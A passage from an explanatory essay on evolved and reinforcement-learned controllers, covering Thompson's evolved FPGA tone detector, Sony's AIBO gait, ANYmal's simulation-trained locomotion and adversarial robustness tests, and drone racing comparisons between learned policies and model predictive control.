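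Chip designers try to prevent such effects by dividing a circuit into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and usually synchronizing everything with a clock. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argue in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that these rules exist to make circuits manageable for people, and that evolution can do without them. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine report from the Sussex laboratory, Taubes gives Thompson's estimate that a human design would have needed 10 to 100 times as many cells as the evolved circuit, or else a clock.

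But the circuit had a narrow operating range:

| Condition | Did the score test it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original corner of the chip, about 26 to 36 °C | Yes | Perfect |
| Other tones above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz, at 31 °C | No | Correct |
| 43 °C | No | At 10 kHz, brief drops from 5 V to 0 V |
| 23.5 °C | No | At 1 kHz, brief jumps from 0 V to 5 V |
| Another corner of the same chip | No | Score about 7% lower |
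| Another chip of the same model | No | Worse performance |

(Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.)

Taubes writes that the evolved circuits stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees, though Thompson's measurements showed this circuit to be less sensitive than that. Taubes also reports that some circuits had come to depend on the computer attached to them. One failed during a public demonstration after Thompson slightly changed the program the computer was running.

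The computer had tested every candidate on the same corner of the same chip, so a circuit lost no points for relying on the exact delays in that corner. When Thompson moved the final population to another corner, one of the other circuits came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson planned to score future candidates on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues later evolved some circuits to work in several areas of their chip, and used evolved transistor circuits to steer a real robot by sight (*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*).

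### An explanation with a hole in it

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published an analysis of the tone detector, using methods drawn almost as much from neuroscience as from electronics. They measured signals inside the chip, fed it unusual inputs, monitored its power consumption, simulated the circuit, rebuilt it from separate chips and examined its evolutionary ancestors.

In each cycle of a tone, the input is high for half the time, giving a pulse of 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Thompson and Layzell found that almost as soon as the input went high, the feedback loops in most of the circuit stopped operating and the cells settled to fixed values. They could then detect no activity until the input fell. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the circuit gave the correct output for a pulse of that length.

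So something in the chip must have recorded the length of the pulse while the circuit was inactive. They built a detector for very short signals that might have been circulating unnoticed, but it detected none. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit worked. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

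They did understand what happened next. The length of the pulse changed how one part of the circuit began to oscillate when the input fell, and the other parts turned that difference into a steady output. The timing of the signals between these parts was critical. All the unconnected cells lay on or beside these signals' paths, which explained why fixing them had an effect.

Thompson and Layzell argued that an evolved circuit may have no parts with separate roles. In that case, they said, engineers should replace the vague aim of understanding the circuit with more precise questions about whether it suits a particular use, such as whether its behaviour will stay within known bounds over a long time.

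That question is important because evolution needs short tests, and some systems work normally for a long time before they suddenly change. For example, suppose a circuit has an internal quantity *x* that starts at zero and changes once in every cycle of a 1 kHz tone by the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *x*ₙ² + *ε*

with *ε* = 10⁻¹², and suppose the circuit works properly until *x* passes 1. Five seconds contain 5,000 cycles, in which *x* only reaches about 0.000000005. To see what happens later, treat the steps as continuous. The equation d*x*/d*n* = *x*² + *ε* has the solution

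*x* = √*ε* tan(√*ε* *n*)

which shoots upwards as √*ε* *n* approaches π/2. This happens after about 1.57 million cycles, or 26 minutes. It then takes *x* only twelve cycles, about a hundredth of a second, to go from 0.1 to more than 1. No part has worn out and nothing around the circuit has changed. A five-second test would have given this circuit full marks every time.

If something reset *x* to zero in every cycle, *x* could never exceed *ε*. Thompson and Layzell found such a reset in the tone detector, because the high half of each cycle forced its cells into a fixed logical state. They concluded that trouble after long use was highly unlikely. Their argument has a gap, since whatever recorded the length of the pulse evidently survived the reset. Still, it gave an engineer a better reason for confidence than a five-second test could, even though nobody knew how the timing worked. For critical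 uses, they also suggested surrounding a complex circuit with simpler error-recovery equipment that could reset the circuit if it failed. Engineers might be able to formally verify this equipment, which is close to a run-time monitor.

### A robot dog for sale

In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Tricksy evolution proves its worth* (1997), Inman Harvey predicted many artificially evolved artefacts and asked, "But how will we decide if they are acceptable?" Sony soon had to answer that question for AIBO, its robot dog.

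Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005) report in *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots* that the crawling gaits Sony's laboratory wrote by hand for a prototype robot managed 5 or 6 metres a minute. A faster gait, the pace, sometimes moved the robot backwards, and the team could not get a trot to work at all. So they had the robot evolve its own gaits. It lined itself up with a coloured strip on a wall, ran towards the strip for seven seconds, and measured how fast and how straight it had gone. The score was speed multiplied by straightness, or zero if the robot fell. The robot ran each gait three times because a single run was a poor measure. Even so, a faulty distance reading could give a bad gait a high score, so the program retested any gait it had used four times as a parent.

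Evolution on the prototype produced a gait that moved at more than 10 metres a minute, but the same gait often performed quite differently on another robot of the same type or on another floor. For the consumer model, the team therefore laid six plastic rods across the carpet to trip any robot that dragged its feet. Each evolutionary run on this carpet took about 25 hours. In tests with three robots on four surfaces, the best gait from this carpet was faster on every surface than the best from a plain carpet. Evolving one of the better gaits further produced one that moved at 9 metres a minute. Sony's quality assurance department approved it, and it shipped in the first AIBO that Sony sold.

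An evolved gait was therefore in a consumer product early on, but the controller was not opaque. Engineers had written a program that moved each foot in a cycle built from sines and cosines, and evolution only chose the program's settings, such as the position of the body and how fast the legs swung. Anyone who knew the program could tell what those settings did. The program was also simpler than the Sussex networks because it used no sensor feedback to adjust the gait. AIBO was a toy, so the weaker form of the objection did not apply to it.

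Hornby and colleagues provide some evidence that a search can find a controller that people have failed to write. Sony's engineers knew how to build the program and what its settings meant, but couldn't find settings by hand that made the prototype trot.

### Does a complex machine have to be opaque?

Harvey later defended opacity itself in *In Praise of Evolution and Opacity*, his notes for a 2009 workshop on creativity. He observes that people do not credit a machine with free will or creativity if they think it is just following rules or behaving at random. He concludes that a machine we could credit with either quality must have a complex and opaque mechanism. Artificial evolution might be needed to build such a machine, because its designer could not follow its workings.

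Harvey supports this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Humans struggle to understand even partly how it works, and it would be absurd to suppose that the worm could understand a brain of that size. Harvey thinks it equally absurd to expect a human brain to understand one with 100 billion neurons.

But an engineer can understand a complex mechanism that they built. A modern processor has billions of transistors, yet its designers can say what its main parts do because they divided it into parts and restricted how those parts interact. Thompson's circuit had 32 working cells, but Thompson and Layzell could not fully explain it because the cells affected one another so freely. Harvey and colleagues had made a similar argument about robot parts in 1992.

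Harvey also writes that creativity is in the eye of the beholder. If so, the mechanism only has to be obscure to the people watching the machine. Programmers can know exactly how their chess program searches for a move and still find the move surprising.

The comparison with the worm leaves out that people studying something can use instruments and computers, keep notes and share the work. Harvey may well be right that nobody will ever understand a person completely, down to the molecules, but engineers seldom need to understand things that fully. Harvey also told Taubes that you can't analyse how evolved robots work, although he had helped write the 1992 paper that did so for two simulated ones.

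Even if the defence succeeded, it would apply to few robots, because an autopilot or a walking machine does its job without anyone crediting it with free will. The better argument for an opaque controller in such a machine is still that nobody can write one by hand that works as well.

Harvey also mentions a practical limit, that evolution can gain at most roughly one bit of useful information per generation. If each of the numbers in the Mini-Cheetah's policy needed one useful bit, evolution would take at least 144,000 generations, or more than a year at the pace of Thompson's experiment. Reinforcement learning can avoid this limit because it uses each batch of trials to calculate a separate adjustment for every number in the policy.

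## ANYmal: a walking robot trained in simulation

In 2019 a group from ETH Zurich and Intel used reinforcement learning to train controllers entirely in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. With these controllers, the real robot walked more accurately and ran faster than it had with the best controller engineers had designed for it. Before then, learning had played only a small part in legged robots. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of six teams completed the challenge in DARPA's Learning Locomotion programme, which ended in 2009, but that learning made up little of their control software.

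ANYmal weighs about 32 kg and has twelve motorized joints, three per leg. Its earlier controllers were made of separate modules that ran in sequence. Typically, one module worked out the next foothold by treating the robot as a point mass on a weightless leg, another planned a path for the foot, and a third made the joints follow it. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues write in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019) that skilled engineers spend months on such a controller and have to tune it again for every new robot or manoeuvre.

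### From the simulator to the robot

The team simulated the robot's rigid parts with ordinary mechanics. They expected their estimates of the parts' masses and balance to be off by up to 20%, because the design files left out cables and electronics. So they trained the controller on 30 versions of the robot, varying the masses by up to 15% and moving the centres of mass and the joints by up to 2 cm. They also added noise to the simulated speed measurements.

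This is domain randomization, as in the Mini-Cheetah's training. Write *ξ* for one set of conditions and *J*(*π*, *ξ*) for the total reward that a policy *π* earns under them. Training looks for the policy with the highest average,

E[*J*(*π*, *ξ*)]

taken over randomly drawn *ξ*. Randomizing more has a price, because a policy that has to cope with everything may do less well at each thing.

The joints were harder to simulate. Each contains a motor, gears and a spring, and several feedback loops and software delays come between a command and the resulting torque. An earlier hand-built model of such a joint had nearly a hundred parameters. Instead of building a model by hand, the team had the robot move its feet up and down for under four minutes while someone disturbed it, and recorded more than a million samples. They used these to train a small neural network to predict a joint's torque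 from its position error and speed, both now and at two moments in the last fiftieth of a second. On data from later walking and running, the network's average error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model that assumed a perfect motor.

To check whether this mattered, they trained two more policies the same way, one with the perfect motor and one with a hand-built joint model they had tuned for more than a week. Neither could take a single step without falling. The simulator was good enough only because it contained those four minutes of measurements from the real machine.

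The policy is a network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units. It reads the motion of the body and joints, the recent history of the joints and the user's command, and gives a target position for each joint. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy drives the simulated robot for up to six seconds at a time under random speed commands. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the robot moves slightly differently each time.
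2. The program adds up the reward that followed each action, counting later reward for less.
3. It calculates how to change every weight in the network so that actions with better results than expected become more likely.
4. It changes the weights, but limits how far the policy's behaviour can shift in one update.

The simulation ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a desktop computer. Learning to walk took nine days of simulated time, or four hours of computing. Learning to get up after a fall took 79 simulated days, or eleven hours. The team then copied the finished weights to the robot's own computer.

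### Eight terms in the reward

| Term | What it rewards or penalizes |
|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Rewards moving at the commanded speed and in the commanded direction |
| Angular velocity | Rewards turning at the commanded rate |
| Torque | Penalizes effort at the joints |
| Joint speed | Penalizes fast joint movements |
| Foot clearance | Penalizes swinging a foot at heights other than 7 cm |
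| Foot slip | Penalizes feet that slide on the ground |
| Orientation | Penalizes a tilted body |
| Smoothness | Penalizes sudden changes in torque |

These terms pull against each other. For every second of walking, the linear velocity term pays

10 / (e^(4*d*) + 2 + e^(−4*d*))

where *d* is the difference between the actual and commanded velocity in metres per second. This is 2.5 for a perfect match and falls towards zero as the error grows. The torque term takes away

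0.005 *k* × (sum of the twelve squared torques)

where *k* is a factor that starts at 0.3 and rises towards 1 during training.

Suppose the command is 1 m/s, and ignore the other six terms. The torques below are made up but about the right size for this robot.

| Behaviour | Torque at each joint | Velocity reward | Total with *k* = 0.3 | Total with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 6 Nm | 0.18 | −0.47 | −1.98 |
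| Clumsy walking at 1 m/s | 9 Nm | 2.50 | 1.04 | −2.36 |
| Better walking at 1 m/s | 8 Nm | 2.50 | 1.35 | −1.34 |

With the full penalty, standing still scores better than the clumsy gait but worse than the better one. A robot that has learned only the clumsy gait might therefore stop walking and never find the better one. Hwangbo and colleagues write that the robot just stands if the penalties on torque and joint speed are high, and moves unnaturally if they are low. So they started *k* at 0.3 and replaced it with *k*^0.997 after each update, which raises it to 0.9 after about 810 updates. Engineers call a schedule like this, which starts easy and gets harder, a curriculum.

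The same two weights affect how closely the finished robot follows its commands. Being 0.1 m/s too slow adds about 0.10 a second to the total penalty, and lowering the torque at every joint from 8 to 7.9 Nm reduces it by about the same amount. If going slightly slow reduces the torque penalty by more than it increases the speed penalty, the robot will go slow, and an engineer who dislikes this has to change a weight and train again.

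Even the shape of the velocity term matters. The team found that with a more usual measure of error, an untrained robot loses so much reward while upright that it does better by falling over, which ends the run.

### Results on the real robot

| Measurement | Learned controller | Best earlier controller |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Average velocity error, random commands | 0.143 m/s | 0.231 m/s |
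| Average turning error, random commands | 0.174 rad/s | 0.278 rad/s |
| Average torque, random commands | 8.23 Nm | 11.7 Nm |
| Average mechanical power, random commands | 78.1 W | 97.3 W |

The paper says the earlier controller's velocity error was about 95% higher, but its figures give 62%. The top speed came from a separate policy that the team trained for running. The earlier controller used a flying trot for the random commands, its only gait that could stably reach 1 m/s. Its most efficient gait, a slower walk, needed about as much power as the learned controller did.

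The learned controller took 25 microseconds to compute a command, using about 0.1% of the robot's onboard computing power, whereas earlier controllers often needed a hundred times as much. It also walked with its knees 10 to 15 degrees straighter, a posture in which the older controller would have fallen much more often. The straighter knees help explain the lower torque. The engineers could explain the robot's efficiency by watching how it stood, without explaining anything inside the network.

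The speed record suggests another advantage of the learned policy, which was trained on a single score for the whole task. In the older design, the planning module did not account for the limits of the modules after it, so it could plan movements the motors could not produce. Researchers later tested this advantage more directly with racing drones.

The team tested recovery by putting ANYmal on the floor in nine positions, one of them almost upside down, and it got up every time. Early trials had been less reliable, and the team had then relaxed a limit on joint speed. To the team's knowledge, nobody had achieved this kind of recovery on a comparably complex four-legged robot. The recovery result is better evidence than the walking results that some controllers can't be written by hand, since engineers had already written several that made ANYmal walk.

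The tests were short, with nine attempts at getting up and a five-minute walk without a failure. But the team also used the policies unchanged for more than three months, during which the weight of the robot's equipment varied by about 2 kg and the robot got a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. The range of masses in training covers the weight change reasonably well, but the team had not randomized spring stiffness.

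### Where the design work went

Hwangbo and colleagues say their method needs only a task description for each new task, by which they mean the cost function, the starting states and the randomization. This description includes more than the task itself. Only two of the eight reward terms, those about velocity, specify the task, while the other six describe how the team wanted the robot to walk.

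The team also had to find by trial and error which moments of joint history to include. When they removed the speed measurements from the policy's inputs, training failed completely, although in theory the network could have computed the speeds from the positions. They chose network units with a limited output because unlimited ones could send extreme commands when the robot got into an unfamiliar state.

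For someone who knew both the task and RL, tuning the walking reward took about two days. Recovery took about a week. Getting the robot to stand up was as easy as the other tasks, but it was hard to put a number on safety concerns such as heavy impacts or collisions with fragile parts. (The person training it had also never worked with a real robot.)

Hwangbo, by then at KAIST in South Korea, later co-wrote a less favourable account, *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023). It describes reward tuning as the most time-consuming part of designing such a controller, often involving ten or more terms and several months. The team instead replaced most of the penalties with constraints, such as a maximum joint angle, which an engineer can read off the robot's specification. This left three reward terms, and they had to change only one coefficient to train controllers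 for six four-legged robots and a two-legged one.

The engineer still specifies more than what counts as success, because much of the design has moved into the reward, the simulator and the training schedule. But the engineers did not specify ANYmal's gait. It learned to trot without being told to, and at high speed it developed an uneven gait that is not common in animals. The engineers had to train the policy to find out which gait their design would produce.

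### A network trained to make robots fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues used a second network to look for weaknesses in a walking controller. They trained this adversary, like the controller, by reinforcement learning, but rewarded it for making the robot fall. At each step it observed the robot's state and chose a disturbance within limits the researchers considered realistic. A penalty kept the disturbances smooth, since real sensor errors seldom jump back and forth.

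The researchers began with a simple controller walking on flat ground in simulation. In 1,000 trials of standard tests, with pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction, the robot never fell. The adversary, within the same limits, made it fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock the robot over with joysticks, and three succeeded.

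Random tests can miss a weakness like this. Suppose a robot falls only if each of ten consecutive pushes comes from the right one of four directions. Random pushes will do that about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576), so a thousand trials will almost certainly miss it. An adversary that can detect which way the robot is leaning can use that information to choose each push.

The researchers next attacked a much tougher controller, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground environments. The adversary could add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own tilt, alter the speed commands, and push lightly on the feet. Any two of these together could make the robot fall, though none could alone. The researchers repeated the test on the real robot with tilt errors and altered speed commands. As in simulation,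 the robot coped with tilt errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance when they reached 3. These conditions were plausible, since the tilt estimate can be wrong by almost 3 degrees in ordinary indoor walking.

They then retrained the controller, using the adversary in 5% of the simulated runs. A newly trained adversary could not make the robot fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot followed its commands about as accurately as before.

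But retraining can leave a similar weakness elsewhere. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately left sideways pushes out of a controller's training. The adversary learned to knock the robot over to the left. After retraining, a new adversary knocked it over to the right. A second round of retraining made the robot sturdier on both sides. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness.

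A policy trained with domain randomization, in this case random pushes, withstood stronger attacks than one trained without it, but the adversary could still make it fall. Because training maximizes an average, a sequence of pushes that almost never comes up at random has almost no effect on the result. The Sussex group had run into a similar problem when robots it scored by their average run did very badly in their worst runs.

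### How a model-based controller falls

A robot can still fall even when engineers can read its controller's equations. Shi and colleagues also used their method on a model predictive control (MPC) controller and made its robot fall in simulation.

However, the cause can be easier to identify. Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas (2025), in *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control*, simulated a four-legged robot carrying a payload that its MPC controller's model did not include. With 4 kg the robot tracked its commanded height and speed poorly, and with 8 kg it failed, because the controller was planning forces for a lighter robot.

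Based on this explanation, the researchers added a term to the model for the missing forces and had the program estimate it while the robot walked. The robot could then carry 8 kg at the commanded speed and height. The estimate is a force, mostly vertical when the disturbance is a load, so an engineer can check whether it makes sense. But the robot could still fall while carrying 8 kg over ground with changing friction. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to sudden changes in foothold and to unexpected contacts, which are hard to describe in an equation.

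### A planner for the feet

*DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches on ANYmal. A model-based planner uses a map of the ground to choose where each foot should land. A learned policy receives the planned footholds, the step timing and the joint angles for landing, and determines how to move the legs.

When a foot lands, the policy gets a reward of

−ln(*d*² + *ε*)

where *d* is the distance from the planned foothold and *ε* is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. Halving the distance is worth about 1.39 whether the foot was 10 cm off or 2 cm off, so the policy still has plenty to gain when it is already close. (The velocity reward from 2019 flattens out near a perfect match.) On flat ground, the feet landed 2.3 cm from their targets on average.

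The older approaches failed in different ways. With model-based control alone, ANYmal stepped into a gap its cameras could not detect. Its movement no longer matched the plan, the scripted recovery routines did not help, and it fell. With an earlier, purely learned controller, which was good at recovering balance, the robot walked into a visible 10 cm gap and got its hind legs stuck. It also failed to use a narrow beam between two boxes.

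The hybrid crossed the hidden gap in five trials and the 10 cm gap in all ten. It then crossed a row of four 60 cm gaps and a 1.8 m beam, succeeding in all four trials on each. With a more detailed planner, it climbed a 48 cm box, 50% higher than the purely learned controller could climb. In simulation, the team also retrained another purely learned controller on the hybrid's training terrain. It did as well as the hybrid where footholds were plentiful, but clearly worse on stepping stones, beams and gaps. This suggests the planner itself made the difference on those obstacles, not just better training. The hybrid needed two weeks of training to reach full performance, though the policy was usable after about a day.

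An engineer can use the plan to explain why the robot aimed for a particular stone, which answers part of the objection. But the policy was trained with faulty maps and learned to ignore the plan when the robot's legs met something unexpected, which is why the robot survived the hidden gap. So the plan explains the robot's steps least well when something has gone wrong. Boston Dynamics has also combined learning with model-based control in its commercial robot Spot.

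### Rough ground by 2026

The 2019 speed record no longer stands. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) reports speeds of 3.0 m/s on flat ground and 2.5 m/s on stairs, slopes and gravel with a newer version of the robot, ANYmal D.

They also handed part of the engineer's work to a program. Their robot had to learn 600 combinations of speed, turning rate and terrain, and nobody can say in advance whether walking slowly on stairs is harder than running on gravel. At each stage, the program measures how much the average reward for each task has risen since the last one, and then picks tasks with probability proportional to

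e^(*rise*/*β*)

where *β* is a constant. If the reward for one task rose by *β* more than for another, the robot practises it about 2.7 times as often. Tasks that are still impossible get little practice, and so do those it has already mastered. The engineers no longer had to put the tasks in order, but they still had nine reward terms to weight by hand.

Learned controllers can still require a lot of hand design. For *Parkour in the Wild* (2025), researchers trained nine separate skills, such as climbing and crossing narrow beams, before combining them in one policy. Each skill needed its own curriculum and reward tuning, which the paper calls "lengthy and cumbersome".

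Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, came closer to specifying only the task. Their main reward is for being at the goal when time runs out, however the robot gets there. The reward has thirteen other terms, one of which penalizes undesired events such as stumbling and slipping. Training runs also end early if the robot lands too hard, and the limits come from measurements of dogs and people. To avoid long tuning, the researchers set the penalty weights to powers of ten. They still simulate ANYmal's joints with a network like the one from 2019.

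The policy from Zhang and colleagues has no separate foothold planner. They say the planner in the 2024 hybrid was sensitive to map errors and limited the robot's agility. They trained the new policy on simple kinds of terrain, and it then handled courses that were not in its training, including the hardest parkour and rubble courses from earlier work. The hybrid's advantage over pure learning on unfamiliar ground may therefore have been temporary.

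The new policy is also a little less opaque than the one from 2019. It weights each point on its map of the ground by how much that point matters for the next movement. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025), which describes an earlier version of this design, reports that the points with high weights showed where the robot was about to step, although the policy had never been trained to mark its footholds. An engineer can use the weights to see which stone the robot will probably step on next, but not to prove that its foot will land there.

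## Drone racing: learned control against optimal control

ANYmal's learned controller was faster than the modular one it replaced, but the two differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Song, Romero and colleagues investigated this question in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) using racing drones, which crash after even a small control error. They compared a policy trained by RL with two kinds of optimal control, a family of methods, including MPC, that use a model of the machine to find the commands that minimize a cost function.

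### Three controllers on one track

The four-rotor drone had to fly through seven gates in order, as fast as possible. A professional drone racer had designed the track. In its hardest part, the drone had to fly through one gate and then dive straight back through another stacked below it. Thirty-six motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position and orientation, so the experiment tested control rather than vision.

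The first controller, trajectory tracking, follows a schedule that takes hours to compute before the flight. The schedule describes the fastest possible flight, specifying where the drone should be at every moment, and MPC keeps the drone as close to it as it can. The second, contouring control, follows a path with no schedule. At every step, it balances making progress along the path against staying close to it.

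The learned policy is a network with two layers of 256 units that flies the drone without a planned trajectory. Its inputs are the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the corners of the next two gates. It outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation. Training takes minutes on an ordinary workstation.

The researchers designed all three controllers with a simple simulation that treats the drone as a rigid body. They tested the controllers in that simulation, in a more realistic one that models the airflow over the propellers, and on a real drone. In the simulations, they started each controller from 50 different positions and added a 40-millisecond delay. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

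| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking had the fastest laps in the simple simulation, but it completed fewer than half of its attempts. The fastest possible plan uses all the drone's thrust, which leaves none for corrections. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when it used trajectory tracking.

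That 0% is for a plan at full thrust. The method's developers had earlier limited the planned thrust to less than the drone could deliver, and the drone then succeeded every time, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control had also flown reliably at 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. Classical controllers could therefore fly this track safely, but their laps took 8 to 14% longer than those of the learned policy, which failed in 15% of its attempts. The learned policy was the better choice for winning a race, though perhaps not for someone who couldn't replace a crashed drone.

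### What each controller tries to do

In trajectory tracking, MPC minimizes a cost that adds up squared errors over the next *N* steps:

*J* = Σ (Δ*x*ₖᵀ *Q* Δ*x*ₖ + Δ*u*ₖᵀ *R* Δ*u*ₖ)

Δ*x*ₖ is the difference between the drone's predicted state at step *k* (such as its position, speed and orientation) and its planned state. Δ*u*ₖ is the same difference for the commands. *Q* and *R* are tables of weights that set how much each kind of error matters, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that each product is a single number. The gates do not appear in the formula because the planner has already accounted for them.

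The learned policy gets a reward at every step for progress towards the next gate:

*r*ₖ = |*g* − *p*ₖ₋₁| − |*g* − *p*ₖ| − *b* |*ω*ₖ|

where *g* is the centre of the next gate, *p*ₖ₋₁ and *p*ₖ are the drone's positions at the previous step and this one, and *ω*ₖ is its rate of rotation. The first two terms give the number of metres by which the drone has come closer to the gate. The last is a small penalty for spinning, with *b* = 0.01. A collision costs 10 points and finishing the race earns 10.

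Suppose a drone flying at 20 m/s falls 40 milliseconds behind its plan, which puts it 0.8 m from where it should be. If *Q* weights all directions equally, the tracking cost is the same as if the drone were on time but 0.8 m to one side. Yet the late drone will still fly through the gate, while the one off to the side may well hit the frame. If the plan already uses full thrust, the late drone can't catch up by flying faster, so the controller may cut a corner instead. The gate-progress reward doesn't include a schedule that the drone would have to catch up with.

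Song and colleagues describe all their objectives, including the gate-progress reward, as stand-ins for minimum time. A drone that starts 10 m from a gate earns about 10 points for reaching it, whether that takes half a second or a minute. Flying faster earns more only because training gives less weight to later rewards and each run has a time limit. The team did not reward lap time directly because a single number at the end of a lap makes it hard to work out which commands were good.

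### A better optimizer or a better objective?

Song and colleagues considered two explanations for the learned policy's success. RL might be better at optimizing and so find better solutions to the same problem, or it might be solving a better problem.

They tested the first explanation by training an RL policy on the tracking cost, with the same weights as the MPC controller. MPC tracked the plan more closely in both simulations, so RL was the worse optimizer, at least for this cost. Both controllers achieved the best possible lap time of about 4.9 seconds in the simple simulation, and both failed in the realistic one.

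For the second, they trained two policies with the same RL algorithm, one on the tracking objective and one on gate progress. They left out domain randomization so that it could not explain any difference between them. Both policies flew well in the simple simulation. In the realistic one, the tracking policy failed, but the gate-progress policy still passed every gate with low lap times. It also flew closer to the centres of the gates, which left more room for error.

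| | Tracking objective | Gate-progress objective |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | Tracks best, fails in the realistic simulation | Not tested |
| RL | Tracks less well, fails in the realistic simulation | Passes every gate in both simulations |

Song and colleagues conclude that RL won because it pursued a better objective, not because it was better at optimizing. The experiments support this well for RL, since only the objective changed between the two policies. The evidence is weaker for classical methods, which were not tested on gate progress. The paper argues that they cannot optimize it because they need a cost that is smooth and preferably convex, meaning without misleading local minima. That argument applies to the methods available in 2023, and some of the same researchers soon found ways round the limitation.

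### The price of a readable plan

A classical controller is readable largely because an engineer can plot its planned trajectory, check that it clears the gates, and compare it with the actual flight. But the controller is limited to tracking that trajectory, even when the drone has fallen behind and a different route would be better.

The readable controller crashed at launch, even though engineers could have explained its every command as an attempt to get back to the plan. An objector can still point out that it was easy to repair, since lowering one thrust limit raised its success rate from 0% to 100%. The learned policy has no such limit to change and would need retraining.

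A controller can keep a readable intermediate step and lose less speed if that step specifies less. A trajectory specifies where the drone should be and when, while a path specifies only where. *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) introduced the contouring controller, which follows a path, and reports that it flew faster laps on a real drone than MPC tracking a time-optimal trajectory. Removing the fixed timing therefore increased speed, and an engineer could still inspect the path.

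Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *MPCC++*, went further and gave the contouring controller a tunnel. The tunnel runs through all the gates, wide in the open and narrow at each gate, and the drone may take any line inside it. They also added forces measured in real flights to the drone's model. A program then tuned the controller's eight weights over 600 simulated trials of three laps each, scoring each trial by

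−(average lap time) − 100 × (share of steps on which the optimization failed)

The controller still optimized progress along a path during the flight, but the program chose the controller's weights by lap time, which measures the real task as directly as a score can.

In ten three-lap flights on the real drone, this controller completed every lap and averaged 5.38 seconds. The learned policy from 2023 had averaged 5.35 seconds with an 85% success rate. Thirty laps is a small test, since a controller that crashed on one lap in twenty would still complete thirty in a row about one time in five. But the result is evidence against the idea that a readable controller has to be slow or fragile. Better tuning alone was not enough, since the older contouring controller succeeded only 59% of the time, at 5.67 seconds, when Krinner and colleagues tuned it with the same program.

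The tunnel also came with a proof. If the model is right and the drone starts in a suitable state, the controller can always find a next command that keeps it inside. However, the computer could not reliably solve the problem with strict walls in real time, so the version that flew had soft ones. Its cost included a penalty of

ln(1 + e^(−100*h*))

where *h* is the distance inside the wall in metres. The penalty is about 0.007 at 5 cm inside, 0.69 at the wall, and 5 at 5 cm outside. This strongly discourages the drone from leaving the tunnel but does not forbid it. Krinner and colleagues say that the change made no practical difference to safety, and their flights agree, but the proof is for a slightly different controller from the one they flew.

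An engineer can also make this drone more cautious by narrowing the tunnel, without any retuning. But the method takes much more engineering than RL. The team had to compensate for delays, handle failed optimizations, and convert the results into commands for the drone's own low-level controller. The controller also needs the gates' exact positions, and it ran on a desktop computer beside the track.

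### MPC inside a learned policy

Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, came closer to filling the empty cell. In their controller, a neural network chooses the weights in the cost function, and MPC then finds the commands that minimize that function. They trained the two together on the gate-progress reward, which required calculating how a small change in each weight would change the MPC's commands.

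On the real drone, this hybrid did about as well as an ordinary learned policy, with a time of 5.40 seconds and a success rate of 87.5%, against 5.39 seconds and 85.7%. It did much better than the ordinary policy in conditions it had not been trained on. In one simulated test, the drone dived through a gust with a force of one and a half times its weight. The hybrid succeeded 83% of the time and the ordinary policy 6.5%, while MPC tracking a planned trajectory never succeeded. The hybrid took eleven and a half hours to train, compared with 21 minutes for the ordinary policy, and 13.5 milliseconds to compute a command, compared with half a millisecond.

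The controller is only partly readable. An engineer can look at the movement the MPC predicts, but the version in the lap-time comparison predicted only two steps ahead, and a neural network set the weights behind each prediction. The MPC part accepts limits on the commands but not on the drone's position, so an engineer could not add a constraint that keeps the drone inside a tunnel.

Optimal control is also limited by how far ahead it predicts. *Soft MPCritic* (2026) tested a form of predictive control that tries many random command sequences and so does not need a smooth cost. Even with a perfect model, the controller could not reliably fly a simulated drone round a course within its limits, because it predicted only a short way ahead. It could do the task once the researchers added a learned estimate of what would happen after the last predicted step. Song's comparison between objectives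 leaves out this limit, which can make an optimizer fail even with the right objective.

### Were the comparisons fair?

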